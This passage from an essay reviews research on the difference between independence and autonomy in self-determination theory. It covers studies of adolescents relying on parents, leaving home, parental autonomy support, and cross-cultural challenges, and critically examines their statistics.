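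The choice of scales probably partly explains this. Several of the fourteen concern mistrust, defiance or fear of being smothered, and only one is simply about who decides. With more questions about everyday decisions and practical help, the second dimension might have looked more like independence.

Independent decision-making loaded moderately on both dimensions (.44 on volition and .37 on distance in the first sample, .31 and .48 in the second). A teenager who decides for herself keeps some distance from her parents by not taking their advice, and on average she also feels somewhat freer. Beyers and colleagues similarly found that young Belgian adults who had left home endorsed their living arrangements more than those who still lived with their parents (r = .39). Independence and autonomy are therefore distinct but somewhat related.

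The two scales that Van Petegem and colleagues wrote themselves, for volitional dependence and volitional independence, correlated at .44. Teenagers who willingly relied on their parents also tended to willingly do things without them, which suggests that reliance and autonomy aren't opposites. The reason may be that some teenagers feel free with their parents, and so can ask for help or turn it down without much fear of the consequences.

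### Five contrasts

Beyers and colleagues list five differences between independence and autonomy. One is that independence describes someone's position in a relationship, such as a daughter's with her parents, while autonomy concerns how well her actions match her own values. Becoming independent is also mainly a task of early childhood and adolescence, but autonomy matters throughout life. Many psychologists regard independence as a Western ideal, whereas self-determination theory holds that people everywhere need autonomy.

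Another difference is that independence may lead a teenager to lose some closeness and support, while autonomy need not. Beyers and colleagues explain this by saying that independence involves giving up bonds with parents. That goes further than their own definition of independence, which is only behaving, deciding or thinking without relying on others. A girl who chooses her own clothes, for example, doesn't give up a bond with anyone. The contrast fits detachment better than independence, and it risks merging the two again.

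A last difference is that someone can have too little or too much independence for her age, whereas autonomy depends on whether her motives are her own. Beyers followed 309 adolescents from age 13 to 17 and estimated that every one of them became more independent of their parents. About half were "early separators", who were already as independent at 13 as the others were at 15. They had more stress and more deviant behaviour than those who separated gradually. Higher independence was associated with more stress or deviant behaviour only among the early separators.

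Beyers measured independence with a shortened version of Steinberg and Silverberg's scale, so some of the early separators may have been 13-year-olds who had stopped trusting their parents. The result may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that independence can come too soon.

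## Evidence on relying willingly on others

Deci and Ryan would expect the woman with the bank account to do well when she lets her brother handle her money, provided she endorses the arrangement. If autonomy required independence, she should be a little worse off. To test this, researchers have to measure how much people rely on others separately from why they do so, and see which of the two is associated with well-being. They have done this mainly with teenagers and university students.

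### Who decides, and why

Van Petegem and colleagues devised the two-step method that Chen and colleagues later used in China. In the first step, 707 Belgian students aged 14 to 20 reported who decides each of 20 matters, such as which clothes they wear, whether they can see friends their parents dislike, and whether they smoke. The answers ran from "my parents alone" (1) to "I alone" (5), and each student's average was their independence score. In the second step, the students rated their reasons for deciding alone on the three matters with the highest scores, and for relying on their parents on the three with the lowest.

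The average answer in the first step was 3.94, close to "I, after talking to my parents". Many students probably settled even the three matters they scored lowest together with their parents. "Reliance" in this study therefore more often means asking for advice than doing as one is told.

Besides well-being, the researchers measured problem behaviour (heavy drinking and ten kinds of rule-breaking, such as fighting) and how close students felt to a best friend or romantic partner. They entered independence and all six kinds of motive into one model, along with age, gender and type of schooling. The table gives the standardised coefficients, and a dash means the link was not statistically significant.

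| | Well-being | Problem behaviour | Closeness to friend or partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone, whatever the reason | – | .33 | – |
| Deciding alone for endorsed reasons | – | – | .30 |
| Deciding alone out of guilt or shame | – | – | – |
| Deciding alone under outside pressure | −.26 | – | −.15 |
| Relying on parents for endorsed reasons | .29 | −.18 | – |
| Relying on parents out of guilt or shame | −.26 | – | – |
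| Relying on parents under outside pressure | – | .28 | – |

Students who relied on their parents willingly had higher well-being and got into less trouble. Once the model included students' motives, how much they decided alone was not related to their well-being. Willing independence was associated with closer friendships, but willing reliance on parents was not. Van Petegem and colleagues suggest that teenagers who are comfortable doing without their parents are freer to invest in people outside the family.

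The link between deciding alone and problem behaviour is the largest in the table, but part of it may come from overlap between the questions. One of the 20 matters was whether the student can hit other people, and one of the kinds of rule-breaking was getting into fights. A student who says that he alone decides whom he hits is likely to score high on both measures. The overlap can't explain the whole link, because the pattern was much the same for every group of matters, including personal ones such as clothes.

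The direction of influence is also unclear, as Van Petegem and colleagues acknowledge. They think that teenagers whose parents force them to give up decisions may rebel by breaking rules. But parents also clamp down on teenagers who are already drinking, which would produce the same .28.

None of these links varied with age. This is slightly at odds with Beyers's finding that independence went with stress and deviant behaviour among early separators. However, Beyers started with 13-year-olds and measured emotional independence from parents, whereas this study measured who makes decisions, and its youngest students were 14.

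### What the .29 means

The coefficient for autonomous reliance looks much stronger than the simple correlations behind it. Autonomous reliance correlated at only .13 with self-esteem and −.09 with depressive symptoms, and deciding alone had almost the same correlations, .10 and −.09. By themselves, these correlations don't support the conclusion that autonomous reliance matters for well-being and deciding alone doesn't.

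The difference appears when guilt is held fixed. Students who valued their parents' input also tended to feel guilty about ignoring it, and the correlation between these two reasons for relying on parents was .52. Guilty reliance in turn correlated at −.14 with self-esteem. Putting these numbers into the formula for two predictors gives a coefficient for endorsed reliance of

(.13 + .14 × .52) / (1 − .52²) = .28,

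which is very close to the published figure, even though that comes from a larger model and a broader measure of well-being.

The .29 compares students who value their parents' input with students who value it less but feel just as guilty. This comparison suits a test of the theory, which is about the effect of one reason as opposed to another. But willing reliance usually comes with some guilt, so a parent who wants to know whether a daughter who likes to consult them is doing well needs the correlation of .13, which doesn't hold guilt constant. At that correlation, about 54 in 100 students who are above average in endorsed reliance would also be above average in self-esteem.

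Another reason not to dismiss independence is that several teams had earlier found that teenagers who decide for themselves about private matters, such as clothes and free time, have higher well-being, while those who decide alone about moral matters and manners are less well adjusted. Van Petegem and colleagues did not find this difference, but they could not test for it well because, for some kinds of matter, students' answers were too inconsistent with one another to form reliable scores.

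### The same questions in China

Chen and colleagues asked 573 Chinese teenagers about a similar list, and combined the motives into the index that subtracts pressure from endorsement. In a model with three predictors of well-being, the coefficients were −.02 (effectively zero) for deciding alone, .13 for endorsement of decisions made alone, and .26 for endorsement of decisions left to parents. (Beyers and colleagues mistakenly give the .13 as .17, which is the coefficient for need satisfaction.) These predictors and gender together accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in well-being.

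Autonomous reliance was again the best predictor, as in the Belgian study, but a teenager can score high on the index either by valuing her parents' decisions or by not feeling pressured to accept them. When Chen and colleagues entered the six motives separately, outside pressure to rely on parents had a coefficient of −.29, and endorsed reasons for deciding alone had one of .21. Endorsed reasons for relying on parents had no significant direct link with well-being, and their simple correlation with it was only .09.

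In the Chinese data, willing reliance was associated with higher need satisfaction, and through that with higher well-being, which gives the theory some support. But these data are better evidence that forced reliance is bad for teenagers, or at least accompanies unhappiness, than that willing reliance is good for them. The Belgian results were nearly the opposite, since outside pressure to rely on parents had no link to well-being once the other motives were in the model. Deciding alone mattered little for well-being in both studies, but the findings were less consistent about which reasons for relying on parents matter.

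Teenagers in both countries also valued deciding for themselves more than relying on their parents. Autonomous reliance evidently exists, but most of these teenagers endorsed it only moderately. In Belgium, the average rating of endorsed reasons on the five-point scale was 4.05 for deciding alone and 3.23 for relying on parents. In China, the averages were 4.18 and 2.95.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the results depended on how collectivist teenagers' values were, meaning how much weight they gave to the group. They split the sample at the average and fitted the model to both halves. Letting the main coefficients differ between the halves did not significantly improve the fit (chi-square improved by 1.51, and about 7.8 was needed for significance). More collectivist teenagers endorsed relying on their parents somewhat more (β = .17), but they benefited from endorsement no more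 or less than the others.

This was a fairly weak test. Splitting the scores into two halves loses information, because someone just above the average counts as fully collectivist. All of the teenagers also came from one country, so the result can't settle the wider dispute about culture.

### Leaving home

Where someone lives is easier to check than who decides about her pocket money. In 2009 Evie Kins and colleagues asked 224 young Belgian adults, with an average age of nearly 23, whether they lived with their parents and why. According to Beyers and colleagues, those who lived away from home were more satisfied with their living arrangements (β = .23), and people who were more satisfied with them had higher well-being (β = .26).

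Kins and colleagues then added people's reasons for their living arrangement to the model, such as staying at home because they fully endorsed it, or living alone because their parents pressured them to. Where people lived no longer had a significant effect, and endorsing the arrangement became the strongest predictor of well-being.

Moving out may still benefit people, because those who had left home also tended to endorse their arrangements more. For example, a woman might move out without much enthusiasm, find that she can have friends round whenever she wants, and come to endorse living alone. Moving out would then have made her happier by giving her an arrangement she can endorse. A researcher would miss this benefit by comparing her only with people who endorse living with their parents as much as she endorses living alone.

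Beyers and colleagues make a similar point, and warn against entirely dismissing the effect of living apart. A 2010 paper by Kins and Beyers supports the warning. They found that young adults who lived independently reached some of the usual criteria for adulthood sooner, and that reaching them predicted higher well-being.

Parents may also affect the decision to leave home. *Leaving Home After High School* followed 333 Turkish adolescents for 18 months and used a preregistered analysis. Adolescents whose fathers supported their autonomy more, for instance by taking their perspective and avoiding pressure, stayed at home longer.

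These adolescents should have left home earlier if supporting autonomy simply meant pushing children towards independence. A plausible explanation is that young people with supportive fathers do what suits them, and that staying at home suits many people in Turkey. But the fathers' support was the only feature of the relationship with parents that predicted anything, and with several features tested, one could have done so by chance.

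### What parents encourage

In *Conceptualizing Parental Autonomy Support* (2007), Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues set out to measure separately how much parents promote independence and how much they support volition, or autonomy. Parents promote independence by urging a child to solve her problems without them. Supporting volition means helping her act on her own values, whether or not she manages alone, by trying to see things from her point of view and giving her a choice where possible.

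In one sample of 396 people aged 17 to 25, most of them women, support for volition predicted better adjustment (β = .21). Promoting independence did not predict adjustment once support for volition was in the model.

*Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Association of Parental Autonomy Support* (Pinquart and Nguyen, 2026) combined 404 studies from 53 countries, with more than 266,000 young people. Support for volition correlated at −.22 with emotional problems such as anxiety and depression, and at −.18 with behaviour problems such as aggression. For promoting independence, the correlations were −.13 and −.07. Children whose parents encourage independence tend to have slightly fewer problems than other children, which is some evidence that independence isn't harmful.

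They may have fewer problems because the same parents tend to do both things. Pinquart and Nguyen cite two studies from 2020 and 2021 in which the two kinds of parenting correlated at between .58 and .70. Taking .65 as a typical value, the formula for two predictors gives these coefficients for emotional problems:

- support for volition: (−.22 + .13 × .65) / (1 − .65²) = −.23
- promoting independence: (−.13 + .22 × .65) / (1 − .65²) = .02

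Among parents who are equally good at seeing their children's point of view, the children of those who push independence harder would have about as many problems as the other children. This calculation is rough because the correlations come from different families, but it fits what Soenens and colleagues found.

The high correlation also weakens this argument. When two scales overlap so much, a model can attribute most of their shared effect to whichever one researchers measured more accurately. Pinquart and Nguyen doubt that overlap explains the difference, and support for volition does have the stronger simple correlations. But measuring a scale less accurately would weaken its simple correlations too. Pinquart and Nguyen could also classify only about 60 per cent of the studies as mainly about one kind of parenting or the other.

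All of these effects are modest. A correlation of −.22 means that about 57 in 100 young people with above-average support for volition have fewer emotional problems than average. In most of the studies, one person, usually the child, described both the parents and the problems. In those studies, the link between autonomy support of either kind and emotional problems was stronger by about .11, a large difference given the overall average of −.18. This may be because unhappy teenagers describe their parents less kindly. Studies that measured problems at a later date found slightly weaker links.

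Kins and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking the parents too. Parents and young adults agreed fairly well about how much support the parents gave (correlations of .39 to .47), and what their reports had in common predicted how far the young adults endorsed their living arrangements.

Support for volition also seems to make teenagers more willing both to rely on their parents and to do without them. Beyers and colleagues describe a 2014 study of 658 Belgian and Greek adolescents by Fousiani and colleagues. Adolescents whose mothers supported volition were more likely to endorse both their independent decisions (β = .36) and their reliance on their parents (β = .42). The figures for fathers were .27 and .29.

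When mothers promoted independence, their children decided more for themselves (β = .36), especially when the mothers also supported volition. When fathers promoted independence, their children decided more for themselves only if the fathers also supported volition. Encouraging teenagers to be independent may not have much effect if they feel that nobody is listening to them.

### Turning to others when upset

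People also rely on each other for comfort. Ryan and colleagues asked 195 American students whom they would turn to in ten emotional situations. Students' overall willingness to turn to others correlated at .29 with well-being. At that correlation, about 59 in 100 of the students who were more willing than average would also have above-average well-being. Students who said they would turn to no one tended to have less energy and vitality (r = −.25). Women were more willing than men to turn to others, but the link with well-being was about the same for both.

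This is good evidence against the idea that relying on other people is a sign of weakness. It is less direct evidence about autonomous reliance, because people can be willing to turn to someone without endorsing their reasons for doing so. A student who says she would call her mother after a bad exam may find the call comforting, or she may know that her mother would be offended to hear about it from someone else. In their second study, Ryan and colleagues changed the wording from "I would turn to" to "I would be willing to turn to", which helps a little, but they still didn't ask participants for their reasons.

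The researchers did ask the first group of students how their parents treated them. To see whom each student favoured, they adjusted the student's reliance on each parent for the student's general willingness to rely on people. Students relied more on their mothers when their mothers supported their autonomy (r = .57), but mothers' support was almost unrelated to how much students relied on their fathers (r = .04). Similarly, fathers' support was related to reliance on fathers (r = .50) but not on mothers (r = .02). Students also relied less on a parent they found controlling.

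People therefore seem to choose whom they rely on, and to prefer those who don't control them. This makes it likely that much of the reliance in these studies was autonomous, though this is an inference.

### One person, several relationships

In the second study, 160 students described up to four relationships each, with their mother, father, romantic partner and best friend. Differences between students accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in willingness to rely on others. The other 71 per cent came from differences between one student's relationships or from measurement error. The study couldn't separate these two, so the relationship may account for less than 71 per cent. Even so, it is misleading to sort people into dependent and independent types if the same student willingly relies on her best friend but not on her father.

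Ryan and colleagues also asked how well each relationship met the students' needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Students were much more willing to rely on people who met these needs, with coefficients between .64 and .76 across the four relationships.

Need satisfaction also accounted for most of the link between reliance and well-being. Reliance alone predicted well-being with a coefficient of .36, which dropped to .08 when need satisfaction was added to the model. Reliance predicted need satisfaction at .68, and need satisfaction predicted well-being at .41 with reliance held fixed. The indirect effect through need satisfaction was therefore .28 (.68 × .41), which together with the remaining .08 makes up the original .36.

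The theory predicts this, since relying on a friend is supposed to help by making a person feel close, capable and free. But the two measures are similar, and each person answered both in the same session. Someone who feels cared for by a friend will naturally say that she would turn to that friend when upset, so some of the .68 may come from measuring the same warm feeling twice.

Relationships with mothers did not fit the pattern. Students did worst when they relied heavily on a mother who did not meet their needs. They did relatively well if they relied on a mother who met their needs, or if they did not rely on a mother who failed to meet them. Ryan and colleagues suggest that some students feel compelled to turn to their mother however she responds, whereas they can more easily avoid an unhelpful friend.

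If that is right, these students relied on others under pressure and suffered for it, as the theory would predict. But the researchers had not predicted the result, found it in only one of the four relationships they checked, and did not measure whether students felt compelled. They said the finding should be replicated before anyone relied on it.

### Reliance in four countries

The third study used a shorter questionnaire with 557 students in four countries. The table shows their average willingness to turn to family and friends, on a scale from 1 to 5.

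| | Students | Family | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 195 | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Russia | 159 | 4.03 | 3.90 |
| Turkey | 94 | 3.52 | 3.30 |
| South Korea | 109 | 3.16 | 3.61 |

Across the whole sample, students who were more willing to turn to their family had somewhat higher well-being (β = .19), as did those who were more willing to turn to friends (β = .16). The link for friends was stronger in the United States than in the other three countries, while the link for family did not differ detectably between countries.

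These effects are smaller than the .29 from the first study. Poorer measures may partly explain the difference, because unreliable scales usually make real links look weaker. One of the four well-being scales, a short measure of self-actualisation, had a reliability of only .40 in Russia and South Korea.

### Which comes first?

Nearly all of these findings come from young people who described their reliance, their reasons and their well-being at the same time. A cheerful teenager may get on better with his parents and therefore be more willing to take their advice. A third factor may also explain both his well-being and his willingness to rely on them.

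Attachment, meaning how secure a person feels in close relationships, is one possible explanation for the link between willing reliance and well-being. *Exploring the Association Between Insecure Attachment Styles and Adolescent Autonomy* (2013) reports a study that followed 327 adolescents over time, using the two-step method. Those who were anxious about close relationships made fewer decisions alone, and felt more pressured both when they decided alone and when they relied on their parents. Those who avoided closeness also felt more pressured when they relied on their parents. A secure teenager might therefore rely on her parents willingly and feel good about her life, even if the willingness did not make her feel better.

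Studies that follow people over time help show whether independence or well-being changes first, and their results are mixed. Pinquart and Nguyen cite a 2020 analysis by Pinquart and Pfeiffer in which emotional distance from parents predicted an increase in psychological symptoms. But Beyers and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Qin and colleagues that followed American and Chinese children from seventh to eighth grade. In both countries, the children who decided more for themselves at the start were doing better emotionally. Those who became more independent also gained in well-being, but only in the United States.

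Both results can be true because emotional distance and deciding for oneself are largely separate kinds of independence. The Belgian and Chinese studies measured decision-making at a single point in time, so they could easily have missed a benefit of becoming more independent over time.

The psychologist Brooke Feeney studied couples in 2007, using reports, laboratory observation and a six-month follow-up. People whose partners accepted their need for support went on to function more independently. She also varied the help that people received from their partners during a laboratory task, because experiments can do more to establish causes. Feeney called the overall result a "dependency paradox", but it would make sense if people take more risks when they know that someone will help them.

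Feeney's work counters the worry that reliance makes people helpless. But its key variable was whether the partner accepted being relied on, not whether the person relying endorsed it, and someone can hate asking for help even when their partner is happy to give it.

In 2010 Netta Weinstein and Richard Ryan studied helpers' motives. In some experiments, they let certain helpers choose whether to help and gave others no choice. People helped by willing helpers felt better afterwards than people helped by reluctant ones. A helper's reasons can therefore matter to both the helper and the recipient, and the woman with the bank account may be better off if her brother is happy to manage her money.

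Pinquart and Nguyen also mention two training programmes, the Parent Check-In and How-to Parenting, that increased parents' autonomy support and improved children's well-being and behaviour. These results suggest that the link doesn't arise only because happy children describe their parents generously. But a programme that teaches parents to listen may improve family life in several ways, and children's greater willingness to rely on their parents would be only one of them.

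None of these experiments changed people's reasons for relying on others while keeping the help the same. A researcher could come closer by giving everyone identical help with a difficult task, letting some people choose it and making others accept it. This would test the effect of willingness, though it wouldn't capture long-term reliance such as trusting a brother with one's savings for years. So far, there is reasonable evidence that people can rely on others and do well, and that reliance under pressure often goes with doing badly, but there is much less evidence that willingness itself makes people better off.

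## Whether the distinction holds across cultures

Most of the evidence so far comes from Belgian and American students. Chen and colleagues found broadly similar answers among Chinese teenagers, but many cultural psychologists think autonomy matters mainly to people who have learned to value it. If they are right, the woman with the bank account does well because her society taught her to act for her own reasons, and a woman from another society might do just as well by doing what her family expects.

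### Agency as meeting obligations

Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama gave this objection its usual form in a 1991 paper on how people understand themselves. Someone with an *independent* self, which they thought typical of Western countries, sees herself as a set of traits that stay the same across situations. Someone with an *interdependent* self, which they thought more typical of East Asia, sees herself as part of her relationships, so being a daughter or a colleague is part of who she is. In 2003 they applied the idea to agency, or people's sense of what it is to act. They argued that independent people think a good action expresses the actor's own preferences, while interdependent people think it responds to what others need and expect.

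In *What Drives Whom?*, Hernandez and Iyengar (2001) theorized that independent people would be most motivated by what they start themselves, and interdependent people by what their group wants. One of their examples is *sunao*, a quality that Japanese parents encourage in their children. It involves going along with others, but the parents see this cooperation as expressing oneself rather than giving oneself up.

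They also describe Joan Miller's comparison of the moral views of Americans and Hindu Indians. The Americans stressed personal freedom of choice, while the Indians regarded responsibilities to others as both mandatory and part of a person's nature. A woman who thinks this way might let her elder brother manage her money because that is what sisters do. If a researcher asked whether she endorsed the arrangement, she might find the question odd, because she sees the arrangement as part of having a brother.

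Choosing may also mean less to some people than to others. *Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) reports, from six studies, that middle-class Indians' choices were less closely tied to their preferences than North Americans' were. People within a country differ too. In an American experiment reported in *When Choice Does Not Equal Freedom* (Stephens, Fryberg and Markus, 2010), people could either accept a gift from the experimenter or choose one themselves. Working-class participants accepted the experimenter's gift more often than middle-class participants did.

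Deci and Ryan can accept most of this, because they don't claim that everyone wants to choose alone or stand apart from their family. But Miller also suggested, in a 1999 passage quoted in Chirkov's *Culture, Personal Autonomy and Individualism* (2008), that in some societies being controlled may go with satisfaction and better-adapted behaviour. Deci and Ryan can't accept that, since they think pressure harms people everywhere.

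### When a mother chooses

The best-known evidence for the objection comes from two experiments that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 1999. In the first, Asian American and European American children did one of six activities. Some children picked the activity themselves, the experimenter picked for others, and the rest were told that their mothers had picked. European American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated, and performed best, when they thought their mothers had chosen.

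The activities were word puzzles. In a 2010 talk, Iyengar said that European American children solved two and a half times as many puzzles when they chose for themselves as when someone else chose for them, whether that person was their mother or a stranger.

In the second experiment, 10- and 11-year-olds played a computer game that taught maths. Some children made trivial choices about the game, such as which icon to use as a game piece. Others played with choices supposedly made by their classmates or by younger children at a rival school. According to Hernandez and Iyengar, Asian American children were keenest and learned most when their classmates had chosen, and did worst when the children from the rival school had. European American children did best when they chose for themselves, and worse when either group chose for them.

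Iyengar and Lepper concluded that personal choice matters less to children with interdependent selves. Deci and Ryan replied that the experiments varied who chose, but not whether the children endorsed the choice. A girl who trusts her mother to know which puzzles she likes may do the one her mother picks as willingly as one she picked herself. Children more easily internalise the wishes of people they feel close to, which would explain why Asian American children welcomed choices made by their classmates but not by strangers.

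This reply explains why a mother's choice might be as good as a child's own, but not why it would be better. One plausible explanation is that doing what their mother chose also makes children feel close to her, which meets a second need, but neither experiment tested this.

It is also unclear whether the Asian American children endorsed their mothers' choices or wanted their mothers' approval, which self-determination theory counts as pressure. Iyengar tells of a girl who asked the experimenter to tell her mother that she had done the puzzle just as her mother said. Her request fits both explanations. In a 2005 study by Lepper, Corpus and Iyengar, the wish to please the teacher correlated with intrinsic motivation at −.14 among white American students and .15 among Asian American students. Both correlations are small, but they suggest that wanting to please someone may not mean the same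 thing in both groups.

### Closeness in Hong Kong

In *Who Makes the Choice?*, Bao and Lam (2008) tested Deci and Ryan's reply with schoolchildren in Hong Kong. They first studied 56 children taking optional after-school courses. Some had picked their own course, while others were taking one their mothers had picked. The children rated how much they liked the course and how close they felt to their mothers.

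Bao and Lam ran an experiment to rule out the possibility that mothers who are close to their children are simply better at guessing what they want. Children in one class picked a word puzzle, while children in another class got puzzles that their mothers had supposedly picked. The researchers had actually matched these puzzles to the first class's choices without asking the mothers. A third study repeated the experiment with teachers in place of mothers.

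The table shows how strongly choosing for oneself predicted motivation (β) among children whose sense of closeness to the other chooser was low (one standard deviation below average), average, or high (one standard deviation above average).

| | Distant | Average | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course, mother (56 children) | .45 | .18 | −.09 |
| Puzzle, mother (58 children) | .59 | .33 | .07 |
| Puzzle, teacher (48 children) | .61 | .35 | .10 |

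Choice considerably affected the motivation of distant children but had no detectable effect on that of close ones. Deci and Ryan would expect this, but it isn't conclusive. Bao and Lam measured closeness rather than varying it, and each experiment compared only two classes, so any other difference between the classes could have affected the result. Children close to their mothers were also highly motivated in general. In the second study, the coefficients imply that they rated a puzzle their mother chose at roughly 5.3 out of 6, which left little room for choice to raise the rating.

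The results for performance were different. Children who chose their own puzzle found more words than the others (16.1 against 13.5 in the experiment with mothers, 16.7 against 12.8 in the one with teachers), and closeness did not reliably change this. A child may be happy to do a puzzle her mother chose but still do less well on it than on one she picked herself. Across all the children, having a choice raised motivation in both experiments, whereas Iyengar and Lepper had found that Asian American children were more motivated when their mothers chose.

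In a fourth study, Bao and Lam asked 99 children why they did their schoolwork and combined the answers into a relative autonomy index. Children with more autonomous reasons put more effort into lessons, whether they felt distant from their teacher (β = .42), about average in closeness (.38) or very close (.35). So closeness seemed to reduce the importance of choosing, but not of endorsement.

Bao and Lam did not measure endorsement in the puzzle experiments, so they could only infer that children in close relationships had internalised the choice. *The Chinese Classroom Paradox* partly fills this gap. Chinese and American children judged the same controlling behaviour by teachers, and the Chinese children found it less controlling. In both countries, children who felt close to their teachers also found it less controlling, and internalisation helped to explain why these children were more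 motivated in class.

### Reasons for following a culture's practices

Another approach is to ask people why they do the things their culture encourages. Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues (2003), in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*, did this with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Chirkov later described the method and added students from Brazil and Canada.

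The questionnaire covered 24 practices. Some were individualist, such as cultivating an identity independent of others, and some were collectivist, such as keeping harmony in one's group. Half of each kind were "horizontal" and treated people as equals. The rest were "vertical" and involved competition or putting the group above oneself. For each practice, people rated how far they did it, or would do it, for rewards; for approval or to avoid guilt; because it mattered to them; or because they had thought it through and fully chosen it (integrated motivation).

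The table shows the average relative autonomy scores, or how far endorsed reasons outweighed pressure.

| | Horizontal individualism | Horizontal collectivism | Vertical individualism | Vertical collectivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6.11 | 6.05 | 3.56 | 5.12 |
| Canada | 3.86 | 4.08 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| South Korea | 5.48 | 4.47 | 1.78 | 1.17 |
| Russia | 5.18 | 4.13 | 2.80 | 2.87 |
| Turkey | 5.41 | 5.44 | 3.81 | 2.30 |
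| United States | 4.62 | 3.65 | 0.69 | −0.71 |

Canadians and Americans have the two lowest autonomy scores in every column. If autonomy were specific to the West, they should have the highest, at least for individualist practices. These averages are hard to compare, though, because people in different countries may use rating scales differently. Americans may also have learned to notice and resent pressure that a Turkish student would barely notice.

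The main result is that, within each of the four countries in the original study, people with higher relative autonomy scores had higher well-being. Well-being was therefore related to people's reasons for following a practice, and people could endorse a practice or feel pressured into it whether it was individualist or collectivist. For example, a Turkish student who puts her group first because she believes in doing so would tend to have higher well-being than one who does it because people would talk if she didn't.

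Chirkov reports a related link between well-being and parents' support for autonomy. The coefficient was .39 among Russian and American high-school students, .36 among Brazilian university students and .35 among Canadian ones, even though the Russians and Brazilians reported less support. The link with teachers' support was weaker. It was significant only in Canada (.20), and not in Brazil (.17), Russia or the United States.

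These results show that people in several countries who endorse what they do tend to be happier, and that researchers can measure endorsement separately from individualism. They don't show that endorsement is equally important everywhere. With 94 students in Turkey and 111 in South Korea, a correlation of .30 in one country would not differ significantly from a correlation of .05 in the other. The numbers of students match those in the four-country study of reliance exactly in three countries and differ by two in South Korea, so the two studies probably used the same students and are less independent than they look.

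### Larger comparisons

Timothy Church and colleagues (2013) studied students in the United States, Australia, Mexico, Venezuela, the Philippines, Malaysia, China and Japan. On average, students in the Asian countries reported that their needs were less well met, but in all eight countries students whose needs were better met had higher well-being.

A 2018 meta-analysis of autonomy alone, by Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda, pooled 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, with nearly 13,000 people. It found an average correlation of about .46 between autonomy and well-being, with no reliable difference between the two regions. At that correlation, about 65 in 100 people who feel more autonomous than average would also have above-average well-being. Mood probably accounts for some of the correlation in both regions.

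Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) tested most directly whether autonomy helps only people who want it. In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, they first asked 685 teenagers in Belgium and China how important each need was to them. Teenagers whose needs for autonomy and competence were met had higher well-being, however much they valued those needs. Meeting the need for relatedness had no separate link to well-being once the model included the other two needs. This fits poorly with Deci and Ryan's claim that all three needs are essential, and with the view that closeness matters more than autonomy in China.

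The second part of the study covered 1,051 people in Belgium, China, the United States and Peru. The researchers checked that the questions worked the same way in each country, which many earlier comparisons had not done. This time each of the three needs predicted well-being separately. The links were equally strong in all four countries and did not depend on how much people wanted more of each need.

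Not every comparison supports this. In 1999 Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues found that satisfaction with oneself and one's autonomy predicted life satisfaction more strongly in individualist countries. They may not have measured autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense, but Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues raise the same problem with some studies that favour the theory, including Louis Tay and Ed Diener's 2011 survey of 123 countries. Anyone who discounts Oishi's result for this reason should discount Tay and Diener's too.

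Culture may also affect whose endorsement counts. Pan, Gauvain and Schwartz (2013) cite a 2007 study by Duane Rudy and colleagues in which individual autonomy was associated with well-being among Canadians of European descent, Chinese Canadians and Singaporeans. Rudy and colleagues also used statements beginning "My family and I" to measure reasons that people shared with their families. Endorsing these shared reasons was associated with higher well-being among the Chinese Canadians and Singaporeans, but not among the Canadians of European descent. Individual endorsement therefore seems to matter in all three groups, but some people also seem to benefit from shared endorsement, which most questionnaires don't measure.

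### Kağıtçıbaşı on distance and agency

The Turkish psychologist Çiğdem Kağıtçıbaşı, who proposed the distance dimension that Van Petegem and colleagues later found in Belgium, thought both sides of this debate confused *interpersonal distance*, which is how separate or connected people are, with *agency*, which she used to mean whether people act willingly or under someone else's rule. Because these are different things, someone can be both close to her family and autonomous.

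Kağıtçıbaşı's explanation of cultural differences is partly economic. In a farming village without pensions, parents depend on their children in old age, and an obedient child is a more reliable source of support than one who might decide to leave. When the family moves to a city and the parents have wages and savings, they need obedience less but still want their children to be close to them. She therefore expected such families to give children more autonomy without becoming as separate as she thought Western families were.

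This fits most of the evidence better than a simple contrast between an autonomous West and a dutiful East. It also makes sense of Markus and Kitayama's findings, if these are mainly about distance. But Kağıtçıbaşı's account of the village explains why parents would demand obedience without showing that obedience is good for the child. Deci and Ryan could agree that the arrangement keeps the family fed and still expect obeying out of fear to harm the child.

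### What would count against the theory

The reply to Iyengar and Lepper is open to suspicion because a defender can use it to explain any result. If following someone else's choice counts as autonomous whenever a person endorses it, the defender can decide whether children internalised their mother's choice by looking at how well they did with it.

Ryan and Lynch were already separating autonomy from independence in 1989, ten years before Iyengar and Lepper's experiments. These dates don't support some critics' suspicion that Deci and Ryan redefined autonomy to escape the cultural evidence. The suspicion is fairer when researchers infer endorsement from its supposed effects, as Bao and Lam did in the puzzle experiments. When researchers measure endorsement and well-being separately, the results can contradict the theory. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues did not find that autonomy helps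 only people who value it, which would have been such a result.

A defender of the theory could still blame the questions for any unwelcome result, and would sometimes be right. In 2011 Miller, Rekha Das and Sharmista Chakravarthy reported that Americans felt less choice and satisfaction when they helped someone because of strong social expectations, but that Indians did not. Scoring "because people expect it of me" as a sign of pressure would therefore misrepresent many Indians. Researchers need to decide what such answers indicate before they see how the answers relate to well-being. Physiological and behavioural evidence could help, since Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) hold that autonomy shows in people's physiology and behaviour as well as in what they report.

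Researchers could test Miller's stronger suggestion by studying women who care for ageing parents in a place where nearly everyone thinks daughters should. Some would feel they had no choice and resent it, while others would regard the duty as their own. Researchers could record each woman's reasons at the start, using questions already checked locally, and follow the women for several years. They would need a large sample and have to allow for differences in money, health and outside help. If the women who felt pressured did as well as the others, and other teams found the same, autonomy would not be a universal need. Most existing comparisons used students, who can often put off such duties or leave them to someone else.

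## Control over outcomes as a separate matter

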